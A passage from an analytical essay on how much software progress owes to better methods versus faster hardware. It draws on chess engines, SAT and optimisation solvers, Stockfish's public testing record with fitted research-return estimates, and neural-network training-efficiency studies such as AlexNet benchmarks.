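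The two results measure different things. "Variation explained" measures how closely the points lie to a line, and a close fit doesn't show what caused the rise. Suppose computing doubles every two years and each doubling adds 50 Elo points, while better methods add another 25 points a year. After 20 years, computing and methods have each added 500 points. Because both grew steadily, ratings plotted against doublings of computing form a straight line. A regression would give 100 points per doubling, with computing explaining 100% of the variation, although methods produced half the gain. Thompson and colleagues include no separate term for methods in this fit, so it attributes to computing any gains from methods that improved in step with hardware.

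Thompson and colleagues measure computing in chess by positions examined per second, which adds to the overlap. That number rises when a programmer writes faster code for the same chip. It also rises when a team spends more on a bigger machine, as IBM did for Deep Blue, the supercomputer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, whereas Grace's comparison is with progress in hardware, not with growth in budgets. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they credit the gains to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

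Their data allow a rough check. Chess ratings in their sample rose 37.6 points a year, while computing power grew 38% a year, or about tenfold every seven years. At 242 points per tenfold increase, computing accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points. But the 242 figure may include some of the gains from methods. The Deep Blue team assumed 200 when planning its hardware. At that rate, computing contributes 28 points a year and methods about 10, a third as much. At 150, computing contributes 21 and methods 17, a ratio within Grace's range. Since the value of extra computing varies so much with a program's strength, none of these figures is unreasonable.

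So the findings don't contradict each other, but neither establishes how much of the progress in chess came from computing power and how much from better methods. Both studies support the weaker claim that computing power has been at least as important as methods. A better estimate requires running old and new programs on the same machine.

### Algorithms in textbooks

Chess ratings and competition results are also limited to a few fields that people chose to follow. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this by starting from 57 textbooks. They took every problem that a textbook author considered important enough to discuss and for which an algorithm guarantees an exact answer. This gave them 113 families of algorithms, such as all the methods for sorting a list by comparing its items. They then traced the improvements in each family through 1,137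 research papers.

Sherry and Thompson count steps instead of seconds, so their measure doesn't depend on hardware. They look at how the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. If an algorithm needs n² steps, a problem ten times as large takes a hundred times as many steps. A new algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers this rate of growth, for example from n² to n log n. The size of the improvement depends on n. Replacing n steps with log₂ n steps saves half the work when n is 4 and three quarters when n is 16.

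Just under half the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, even for very large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. These large gains usually came when someone found an algorithm whose number of steps grows as a power of the problem size, n, to replace one whose number of steps grows exponentially. One such problem is arranging a search tree so that lookups are as quick as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³ and Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n, which no exact method has beaten since.

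| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| one thousand | 6% | 18% |
| one million | 15% | 30% |
| one billion | 28% | 43% |

Counting steps in this way ignores constant factors, so an algorithm could rank higher by this measure but run slower on any real machine, as some fast methods for multiplying matrices do. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full step counts of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families and found that the constants had not grown systematically. They concede that the families they couldn't reconstruct may be worse.

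Progress in a typical algorithm family is also much less smooth than the rise in chess ratings. After the first algorithm, a family had an average of 1.44 improvements in its entire history, often large and decades apart. A chess engine has hundreds of small parts that can each be improved a little, so its overall progress looks smooth. A single algorithm for a precisely stated problem can be improved in far fewer ways.

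Discoveries peaked in the 1970s, when researchers found the first algorithms for 23 new families and improved 34% of the families then known. Both rates fell in later decades. Ideas getting harder to find would explain the decline, and Sherry and Thompson mention that the easy innovations may have been "fished out". But they also suggest that researchers may have turned to approximate methods, or that some algorithms had reached the theoretical optimum. The Jones law, in which progress gets gradually harder, doesn't describe this last case. With any finite β, enough additional effort always produces progress, but once an algorithm reaches a problem's proven minimum number of steps, no amount of effort lowers the exponent of its running time.

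The record alone rarely shows whether a family that has stalled for decades has reached such a minimum. Sherry and Thompson allow that some stalled families may already be optimal, while others may have received little attention or may remain intractable at the sizes they considered. If few people worked on a problem, low effort could explain the flat record even if ideas had not become harder to find. Estimating β would require a count of the people who tried and failed, which textbooks don't provide.

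A tiny improvement after a long stall would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose someone lowers the number of steps for a problem from n² to n^1.999. Ignoring constant factors, that saves about 1.4% of the work on a list of a million items, so the family would still count among those with little or no progress. But we can't infer from that small saving how much the next improvement could save, or how much work went into the attempts that failed.

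## Running old and new programs on the same hardware

The most direct way to separate the effects of better methods and faster machines is to run the old program on the new machine and the new program on the old one. In July 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a careful experiment of this kind with chess engines. His proposal, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, explains why a single number can't describe the result.

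### Two matches, two answers

In one match, the old engine runs on a machine of its own time, and the experimenter finds the least computing power a modern engine needs to beat it. In the other, the modern engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computing power the old engine needs to win. Christiano gives an example in which the new engine wins with 1% of the old machine's computing power, while the old engine needs 10,000 times that of the new machine. In this example, efficiency has risen 100-fold at the old level of play and 10,000-fold at the new level.

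Both figures would be correct. A modern engine may contain techniques that hardly matter when it looks a few moves ahead but save a lot of computation when it looks twenty moves ahead, and a programmer in 1995 had little reason to develop them. The extra factor of 100 in the example is progress in adapting to bigger computers. Most published rates of progress were measured on hardware between the two extremes, so they include some of this adaptation, and how much depends on the machine.

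Christiano wanted to know how fast software would improve if research effort on it rose enormously. Past adaptation of software to newer hardware is a poor guide to that, because it became possible only as computers grew more powerful. Researchers with a fixed stock of machines could not count on more such adaptation.

The match on old hardware understates how good an engine for a 1995 PC could be by now, because few people still write them. Christiano therefore suggests using the modern engine that plays best on a tiny computer, even if another is stronger on a large one. He would also limit it to the old machine's memory, and remove its stored openings and endgames if producing them took more computing than the old engine's developers had available.

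### Hippke's chess experiments

Hippke had already run part of this experiment in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), imitating slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine. With the computing power of a 486 PC from 1994, the engine still played at Kasparov's level, about 2,850 Elo. Deep Blue used 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated that better methods had reduced the computing power needed by at most two to three orders of magnitude, and found that the reduction was smaller on the even slower 386 PCs.

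In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke used measured speeds of Stockfish 8 on old processors and moved the date to 1997, about nine years before the PC programs of the time reached that level. The date is rough. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 runs Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move that Hippke used for calibration. Hippke's ratings put the engine near 2,980 with that much computing, already above Kasparov. But in a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke acknowledges giving Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486.

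Running an old engine on a new machine proved harder. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first chose Fritz, a leading program of 1997, but its early versions can't communicate with the software that runs automated matches. Hippke instead used Rebel 6, another strong program of the 1990s, which could do so through an adaptor. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish.

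If one program wins every game, the match gives only a lower limit on the rating gap between the two. Rating lists put Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium 1,129 points below Stockfish 13, and by the Elo formula even that gap should produce about three draws in 1,000 games. The gap should have been smaller with Rebel on a modern machine, so the adaptor may have handicapped it, or the formula may fail for gaps this large.

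Hippke then chose two engines released eight years apart, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021, and played games of 30 seconds or less. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing raised its rating by 189 Elo points.

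The two versions are 379 points apart on a list that includes many engines, and 631 points apart in Stockfish's tests against itself, which exaggerate differences. Hippke divides the 189 points gained from hardware by each gap and concludes that hardware explains 30–50% of the progress and software 50–70%. This undercounts software because both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so the 189 points should be added to each gap to get the total. Software then supplied 379 of 568 points, or two thirds, with the smaller gap and about three quarters with the larger. Measured in doublings of computing instead of Elo points, software contributed five and hardware three, which gives software five eighths of the total.

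Even the eightfold figure probably overstates the gain from hardware. Part of it comes from additional cores, and cores sharing a search duplicate some work. Most engines written before about 1996 could use only one core, or used several very inefficiently. Other complications seem smaller. Hippke estimates that endgame databases are worth about 50 points and extra memory only a few, and considers opening books minor.

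Hippke did not run the opposite match, with Stockfish 13 on very little computing power against Stockfish 3 on its 2013 hardware, so the experiment can't show how much of the 32-fold gain is adaptation. The Stockfish developers' comparison of versions 14 and 17 has the same limitation.

### Computing used during development

A match on equal hardware doesn't control for the hardware used to develop each program. In *The future of computer chess* (2025), another TalkChess thread, one member doubts that chess software has improved for any reason other than better hardware. He points to a program by Ed Schröder that reached 1,950 Elo on a 5 MHz processor with 8 kilobytes of working memory, and challenges today's programmers to beat it on the same machine.

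Another member replies that one could easily do this by taking the best engine of that time and optimising all its parameters on a modern computer. A third objects that such tuning is possible only with plenty of hardware. Nobody in the thread played the match. The two replies are compatible. Tuning would make the engine more efficient on the old machine, so A would rise, but it would also use far more experimental compute than anyone had in the 1980s.

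Hippke's result has the same ambiguity. Since version 12, Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network that took modern computers to train. The 32-fold gain of version 13 over version 3 therefore includes whatever that network contributes. Christiano had preferred a version from before the network was added.

### A race between SAT solvers

Programs for logic problems are easier to swap between machines because their standard input format dates from 1993. A SAT solver takes a formula with many true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran three modern solvers on a 1999 PC and three old ones on a 2019 server (*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, 2020). Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. Together, the modern solvers on the old PC solved 124 problems,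 the same number as the old solvers on the new server.

Some of the old solvers' answers were wrong. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) calls the experiment "bogus" for ignoring this. For instance, zChaff wrongly reported after a tenth of a second that one formula had a solution. In an extended version from 2021, Fichte and colleagues checked the answers and replaced zChaff and another faulty solver. The table shows how many of the 200 problems each group then solved.

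| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old, average of three | 41 | 91 |
| New, average of three | 92 | 186 |
| Old, solved by at least one | 53 | 134 |
| New, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

On average, twenty years of better hardware helped as much as nearly twenty years of better methods. Hardware helped slightly more if a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solved it. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a later overview, cites this comparison as evidence that algorithmic progress dominates, but in these results hardware and algorithms contributed about equally.

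New solvers also gain more from the new machine. On average, they solve 51 more problems than the old solvers on the 1999 computer and 95 more on the 2019 one. The mix of easy and hard problems could explain part of this, but some solvers clearly depend on modern hardware. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, solved 187 problems on the new machine, one fewer than a solver from 2016. On the old machine, it solved 72, while the 2016 solver solved 105. Fichte and colleagues found no sign that MapleSat19 had run out of memory and suspect its developers tuned it for modern processors with large caches.

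Faster hardware does little for an outdated method. If each additional variable doubles the work, a machine 20 times as fast can handle only about four more variables in the same time. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote SAT solvers based on methods from several periods, all in the same style and without hardware tricks. His version of a 1960s method solved six problems on both the slower and the faster machine. His version of the method that replaced it around 2000, which learns a new constraint from each dead end, solved 30 on the slower machine and 98 on the faster one.

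Biere and colleagues later made a broader comparison on one type of machine from 2016. They repaired the code of old solvers and ran competition winners from 1992 to 2022 on six sets of problems. Newer solvers solved more problems on every set, with small exceptions. Progress was slow in most years but jumped every three to five years, for example when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that, as organisers and competitors, they have a stake in showing progress. Developers also tune new solvers on past competition problems, but this can't easily explain why recent solvers do so well on the set from 2002. The study confirms that methods improved, but it doesn't compare their contribution with that of hardware.

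### Twenty years of mathematical programming

An estimate of both contributions exists for another class of problem solvers. A linear program describes a planning problem, such as finding the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets certain requirements. Its costs and requirements are sums of the chosen quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send. This makes the problem much harder, because a solver may have to search through many combinations.

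In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) first measured how much faster hardware had become. They timed a routine that had not changed between the old and new versions of one solver, and it ran about 20 times as fast on a 2019 processor as on a Pentium III. They then ran old and new solvers on the 2019 machine and, for each problem, compared the fastest of up to three solvers from around 2001 with the fastest of up to five from around 2020.

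Over twenty years, better methods made linear programming about nine times as fast and mixed-integer programming about 50 times as fast. Speed therefore doubled every 6.3 years for linear programs and every 3.5 years for mixed-integer programs. Hardware speed doubled every 4.6 years, which made it about 20 times as fast over the same period. If the two computers in the SAT race also differed in speed by a factor of about 20, the near-tie implies that SAT methods became roughly 20 times as efficient.

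Part of the ninefold and 50-fold gains came from adapting the solvers to newer machines. The new solvers could use eight cores and far more memory, while the old ones mostly used a single core and could not use the newest processor instructions. Koch and colleagues note that developers had tuned the new solvers on some of the test problems.

### Problems the old program cannot finish

The 50-fold gain applies only to the 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours. The newest set has 240 problems, including 149 that no old solver could finish within a day, even on the modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149, measured by the geometric mean to limit the influence of extreme values.

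Leaving out problems that a program never finished ignores the cases where methods improved most. Including them requires assigning that program a running time, commonly either the time limit or, as a penalty, a multiple of it. Koch and colleagues show how this choice affects the average speed-up on the newest set.

| Time counted for an unsolved problem | Limit of 1 hour | Limit of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
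| The time limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The solvers are the same in every cell. A longer time limit raises the figure because the old solvers use all the extra time on the problems they can't solve, while the new ones have already finished. Koch and colleagues therefore report the 50-fold speed-up and the 149 newly solvable problems separately.

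The choice of problems also affects the result. Koch and colleagues say the newest set includes a problem only if at least one modern solver could finish it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. The four-hour rule excludes problems on which nobody has made enough progress, which makes the new solvers look better.

Other estimates for mixed-integer programming are far higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold gain from methods alone between 1991 and 2015. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a doubling every 13 months over 21 years on fixed hardware, or about 700,000-fold. But Koch and colleagues cite a comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of the solver CPLEX that found an average gain of 68-fold. The 1991 version could finish just 15% of the problems in that study within the limit of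 30,000 seconds, so the limit largely determined how slow it appeared to be.

The 1990s also seem to have been an unusually good decade. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a single release that brought an almost tenfold speed-up, mainly by adding techniques called cutting planes. Ralph Gomory had published some of the underlying theory in 1958. Comparing that year's gain with the number of people then working on solvers would make research look extremely productive, because it leaves out the earlier work.

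More computing would have been a poor substitute for these methods. With twelve times as much computing time, 24 hours instead of two, the old solvers solved only 14 more problems. According to Koch and colleagues, a problem usually becomes solvable through a better method. Better methods and hardware then both make it faster to solve, until it is so easy that only hardware still helps. The measured share of progress due to methods therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard problems, as Grace's rates for logic solvers did.

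Methods and hardware do not always reinforce each other as they did in the SAT race. Most new methods in mixed-integer programming reduce the number of cases a solver has to examine, which leaves less work for additional cores to do in parallel. Koch and colleagues also report that each new idea helps with a smaller share of problems than the last, although solvers still improve significantly with every release. The shrinking share fits the view that ideas are getting harder to find, but the researchers give no figures for research effort.

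Since 2020, graphics chips have made it harder to compare solvers on equal hardware. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them at the time. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) presents a linear programming solver designed for graphics chips and tests it on an Nvidia H100, while the conventional solver it is compared with runs on an ordinary desktop processor. In *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025), one such method takes 3 seconds to solve a problem that takes the commercial solver Gurobi 31 minutes. On another problem, Gurobi takes 7 minutes, the same method takes more than three and a half hours, and four similar methods fail to finish within five hours. A solver from 2001 can't use a graphics chip, so running it on the same computer as a new solver would no longer separate the speedup due to the new method from the speedup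 due to the chip.

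## The development log of the chess engine Stockfish

Running old and new programs side by side shows how much methods improved, but not how much research the improvement took. Stockfish, a free, open-source chess engine, has a public record of both. Since 2013, volunteers have tested changes to it on a shared system called Fishtest, which publishes the results. Erdil and colleagues used this record to estimate β and λ separately. They could not do so for the US economy, where research effort and productivity rose almost in step, but the number of tests on Fishtest is much less closely correlated with Stockfish's efficiency.

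*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, summarises the work Erdil and colleagues did there. It gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than the estimates for other kinds of software, because most of the others rest on a single average rate of progress.

### How Fishtest tests a change

A developer with an idea edits the engine's code and submits the new version. As Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains, volunteers' computers then download the old and new versions, play them against each other and send the results to a central server. Testing usually has two stages. In the first, each side has 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. A change that passes moves on to the second, where the games are six times as long.

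As games finish, the server keeps comparing two hypotheses, roughly that the change adds nothing and that it adds a specified small amount of strength. It stops the test when the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so the number of games isn't fixed in advance. A bad idea usually fails quickly, but confirming a small improvement can take hundreds of thousands of games.

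*Stockfish*, a running log of accepted changes on the Open Chess forum, lists a typical change from May 2025 that needed 31,648 short games and 177,720 long ones to pass testing. It gained about 1.2 Elo points in the long games, which is an efficiency gain of less than 1% by the exponential rule for converting rating points. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* puts a long game at about three minutes on one processor core, so testing this change took about a year on one core. Another change, recorded in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250426-1943* (2025), needed 400,470 long games, or more than two years on one core.

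Most ideas for improving Stockfish fail. For version 15, released in 2022, the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about one in 65, according to the release notes. Volunteers' computers had played roughly a billion games in the preceding year.

### Two series from one project

Adding up the measured gains of all accepted changes would overstate progress, because a change is more likely to pass if luck inflated its test results. The developers therefore play the current version against a fixed earlier release from time to time. They call these matches regression tests, although their main purpose is to track progress. Each consisted of 40,000 games in August 2020, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

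Erdil and colleagues extracted 255 measurements of the engine's strength from this record, covering 2013 to 2024, and converted them into efficiency. The difference between two such measurements has a statistical error of two to three Elo points, or about 2% in efficiency, which is small compared with the average yearly gain of nearly 80 points. They measure research effort by the number of tests that Fishtest completes each day, averaged over the previous 30 days for plots and growth rates.

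### A Jones law with luck and jumps

The Jones law has no room for luck, so the same effort at the same level of efficiency always produces the same progress. To add luck, it helps to rewrite the law first. Multiplying both sides by βA^β gives

d(A^β)/dt = βθ I^λ.

A no longer appears on the right-hand side, so a fixed effort always adds the same amount to A^β, however advanced the engine already is. If β = 0.5, for example, running the same number of tests each month adds the same amount to the square root of efficiency each month.

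In the random version, this monthly amount varies. Erdil and colleagues treat A^(−β) I^λ as the speed of a clock, which runs faster with more tests and slower as ideas get harder to find. When the clock runs twice as fast, one month brings as much expected progress and random variation as two months did before.

They also had to choose a probability distribution for the luck. For US productivity, they used the bell curve, which is the usual choice. It suits small ups and downs but gives very large changes almost no probability. Stockfish had a very large change in August 2020, when its developers added NNUE, a neural network small enough to evaluate positions quickly on an ordinary processor. Until then, the engine had evaluated positions using rules that programmers wrote and tuned.

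*Useful data* reports results from very fast games between old versions. The engine gained 231 points in the four years from version 7 to version 11, and another 174 from version 11 to version 12, the first with NNUE. By the exponential rule, that release made the engine 3.4 times as efficient. The gain depends on the hardware because newer processors run the network faster, and the developers warn that comparisons between NNUE and the old evaluation therefore shift with the mix of volunteers' machines.

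If the model's random variation followed a bell curve, this jump would be almost impossible unless the model overstated the size of ordinary fluctuations. Either problem could distort the estimates of β and λ. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a family of distributions that also allows rare, large upward jumps. Even then, jumps like the one in 2020 are uncommon in simulations of the fitted model.

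The last step was to find the values of β, λ and the parameters for luck that make the recorded sequence of measurements most probable. Refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data gave the standard errors.

| | Best fit | Standard error | What the value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea difficulty, β | 0.476 | 0.066 | After a tenfold rise in efficiency, the same effort yields a third of the growth rate |
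| Returns to parallel effort, λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Twice as many tests raise the growth rate by 31% |
| Returns to research, r | 0.825 | 0.15 | In the long run, twice as many tests make the engine about 1.8 times as efficient |

By these estimates, ideas for improving Stockfish are clearly getting harder to find. After a tenfold rise in efficiency, the same number of tests would produce about a third of the old growth rate (10^(−0.476) ≈ 0.33), and the project would need about 16 times as many tests to restore the old rate. But because β is well below 1, a fixed number of tests per year still adds a larger absolute amount to efficiency each year than the year before.

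The low λ matters as much as β. It means that doubling the growth rate at a given moment takes almost six times as many tests. A plausible explanation is that developers test their most promising ideas first, so extra capacity goes to weaker ones. Accidental duplication is unlikely to be the main reason, because developers can look up earlier tests and are told to do so. The estimate of r is only 1.2 standard errors below 1, so the data don't rule out a value above 1.

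### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

Efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the model's estimate of 0.825. The ratio equals r only when efficiency growth is steady, and the estimated exponents imply that it was far from steady. By those exponents, more tests raised the growth rate by 0.392 × 23%, or 9% of its value, each year, while harder ideas lowered it by 0.476 × 55%, or 26% of its value. The growth rate should therefore have been falling by about 17% of its value a year. It would settle only at 0.825 × 23%, or 19% a year.

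Suppose the number of tests grows 23% a year for ten years and luck has no effect. With these exponents, efficiency growth can average 55% a year only if it falls from about 165% to about 30%, or from about 235 rating points a year to about 42. The average does not show this decline, and using the simple ratio means treating early gains that cannot last as the normal return on research.

All this assumes that the model is right. If the model overstates how fast ideas get harder to find, part of the threefold gap comes from an error in the model rather than in the ratio.

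### How strong is the evidence?

To check whether the number of tests matters at all, Erdil and colleagues refitted the model with λ fixed at zero, so that the rate of efficiency improvement doesn't depend on how many tests the volunteers run. The full model fits significantly better, with a p-value of 0.004. The same test for the US economy gives a p-value of 0.13.

Erdil and colleagues also fitted both models to the first 80% of the measurements and used them to predict the rest. The later measurements were about 16 times as probable under the model in which tests matter. This ratio combines about 50 measurements, so the average advantage on each is less than 6%. They chose the 80% cut-off deliberately, because an earlier one would have left the 2020 jump out of the data used for fitting, and the comparison would have depended mainly on which model happened to allow for larger jumps. They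 accept that extra control variables or a different form of the model could overturn the finding.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that more tests cause faster progress. When a new method opens up, developers have more ideas to try and volunteers may lend more computers, so tests and progress rise together and the estimate of λ is too high. If developers instead test more when progress stalls, the estimate is too low. The standard remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing the number of tests, such as an unrelated event that took many volunteers' machines offline, but Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable.

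The number of tests is also an odd measure of research. As Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains, some tests only check that simpler code doesn't weaken the engine. Others try a new value for one constant, and developers may test variants of the same idea four or five times. The number of tests therefore tracks experimental compute more closely than it tracks ideas or the time people spend on them. If the number of tests doubles while the number of developers stays the same, progress may speed up by less than it would if both doubled. The estimate of r would then be too low for research effort as a whole.

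The number of tests may understate the growth in computing used for testing. The number of games needed to detect an improvement is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so an improvement half as large takes four times as many games. If typical improvements have shrunk, each test uses more computing than it once did, so real effort has grown faster than the number of tests and the estimated r is too high.

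The years after the 2020 jump are difficult to reconcile with the Jones law. In the model, a jump in efficiency makes the next improvement harder to find, so after a 3.4-fold rise, the same number of tests should produce growth at 56% of the old rate. Yet in the same series of very fast games, Stockfish gained 222 points in the 19 months from version 12 to version 15, more than twice its yearly pace before NNUE. With a λ of 0.392, that would take over twenty times as many tests. It seems more likely that the network opened up new ideas, such as better network designs and training data, an effect the law does not include.

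### How draws affect the estimate

Draws hold down the ratings of the strongest engines, so converting rating points into efficiency at a fixed rate may also understate their progress. Two direct measurements of computing show how large the error could be. Hippke measured a 32-fold gain between versions 3 and 13, or 43% a year. The developers found that Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time in short games to match Stockfish 17, released about three years later, which is a gain of 56% a year.

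| | Versions 3 to 13 | Versions 14 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap in Stockfish's own tests | 631 points | 165 points |
| Yearly growth in efficiency, by the exponential rule | 55% | 36% |
| Yearly growth in efficiency, measured directly | 43% | 56% |

Growth slowed by a third according to the rule used for the estimate, but sped up according to direct measurements, even though only the earlier period includes the arrival of NNUE. The two direct measurements used different hardware and time limits, so the acceleration may not be real. But if the rule exaggerates the slowdown, the estimated β is too high and the estimated r too low, which seems to be the most serious weakness of the chess estimate.

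### The record up to 2026

Computer chess enthusiasts have been predicting for years that Stockfish has run out of improvements. Uski (2024), in *Stockfish development in crisis?*, complained that progress was fading even though Fishtest sometimes had 70,000 processor cores. Another forum member replied that people had been saying for years that the project could not improve further. Stockfish has had three more major releases since then, and version 19 was still the latest in November 2026, according to Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*.

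The table shows the gains the developers reported in their release notes. In these matches, the engines usually play each opening twice, swapping colours between games, and the last column compares how many of these pairs the new version won and lost.

| Release | Compared with | Months between releases | Elo gain | Pairs won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | version 15 | 14 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
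| Stockfish 17 | version 16 | 14 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 | version 17 | 17 | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | version 18 | under 10 | up to 44 | over 3 |

Measured in Elo points, Stockfish's progress has not slowed since 2022. The engine gained about 42 points a year between versions 15 and 16, and more than 50 a year between versions 18 and 19. The ratio of game pairs won to lost suggests smaller improvements. *Useful data* describes a rating that is based on the logarithm of a similar ratio and depends much less on the choice of openings than Elo does. On a logarithmic scale, the monthly gain in the pair ratio fell by more than a third after version 16 and has changed less since.

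Progress within a release is still uneven. *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025), a thread on TalkChess, quotes two successive regression tests in which the lead over version 17 on a single core rose from about 32 points to 45. The developers had just introduced a network that takes as input which pieces are under threat. Version 19 brought up to 44 points more, although one tester in the thread had expected progress to stall again.

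It is harder to tell whether gains per test have fallen. The four releases add up to as much as 186 points, or a 3.7-fold rise in efficiency by the exponential rule. With a β of 0.476, the same number of tests should now produce growth at just over half the 2022 rate. To keep the old rate, the project would need about five times as many tests, but if the number of tests had grown by 23% a year, it would have less than tripled. So either testing grew unusually fast, or gains per test fell less than the model predicts. The release notes for versions 18 and 19 don't give the number of tests, so they don't show which happened.

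A growing share of the work also takes place outside Fishtest. The developers had more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a rival open-source engine, available for training the networks in version 18. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. The number of tests doesn't reflect the computing used to train Leela or Stockfish's own networks. Gains per test may therefore have held up partly because the project relied more on this other computing.

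Independent testers now have difficulty detecting the progress. In a tournament SCCT (2026) ran with strong openings, versions 17 and 18 finished three points apart, each with a margin of error of five points. The leading engine drew 73% of its games. The developers had measured a gain of up to 46 points between the same two versions.

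## Computing cost of reaching a fixed result with neural networks

Researchers usually want to track how much computing it takes to train a neural network. They choose a score on a standard test and find, for each year, the least computing anyone had used by then to train a network to that score. They use a test because most neural networks, unlike chess engines, can't play matches that show how much stronger one is than another.

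This fixed-target method avoids the weak point of the Elo estimates because it doesn't need a rule for converting scores into computing. Most of its own weaknesses come from the choice of target.

### AlexNet-level image recognition

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, is the best-known use of the method. It measured progress against AlexNet, the network that started the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs, mostly from public code, and recorded how much computing each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

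The computing used in a training run is proportional to the operations per image times the number of images times the number of passes through them. AlexNet made 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion to reach the same accuracy. Both trained on the same images, so EfficientNet-b0 needed (90/4) × (0.77/0.39), or about 44, times less computing.

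A 44-fold gain over 84 months gives a doubling time of 84 × ln 2 / ln 44, or about 15 months, close to the 16 months reported in the paper. Under the original version of Moore's law, hardware would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years.

| Record holder | Year | Saving from fewer passes | Saving from fewer operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
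| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Some well-known advances are missing from the table because they didn't reduce the computing needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11, for example, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more computing to reach AlexNet's score.

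The result also depends on how each network was trained. AlexNet's accuracy was already 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. For every network they trained except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the network at each step. This often cut the computation that later networks needed to reach the target by a factor of two to four, but hardly changed their final accuracy.

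Other choices lower the estimate. Developers usually tune a network for its final accuracy, not for how quickly it reaches an earlier network's accuracy, so the later networks could probably have reached 79.1% with even less computing. The method also leaves out the gains from AlexNet itself. Matching its accuracy with the methods of 2011 might have taken an enormous amount of computing, but nobody ran that experiment. Hernandez and Brown think such new capabilities account for more progress than the savings they measured.

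They found that efficiency doubled at a similar rate, every 17 months, for matching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015. Translation improved much faster. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 system a fifth of the way through its training run, using 61 times less computing. Efficiency in translation therefore doubled every six months over three years.

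Their shortest doubling time, 25 days, shows how measuring progress on a new target can mislead. OpenAI trained a program to play the video game Dota 2, then trained it again from scratch two months after its big match, using a fifth of the computing. But the first run had lasted ten months, during which the developers repeatedly altered the network and the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks. The rerun didn't need the extra computing these changes had required. A first success often includes such extra computing, so the amount needed may fall steeply just afterwards without any new discovery.

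Measuring in dollars distorts estimates of algorithmic progress further. In the DawnBench contest, the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184-fold within about a year, from $2,323 to $12.60, while the operations needed had fallen only tenfold in four years. Cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips contributed to the difference. The expensive starting point did too, as measuring from another early entry, which cost $1,113, would roughly halve the gain.

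### Practice data in reinforcement learning

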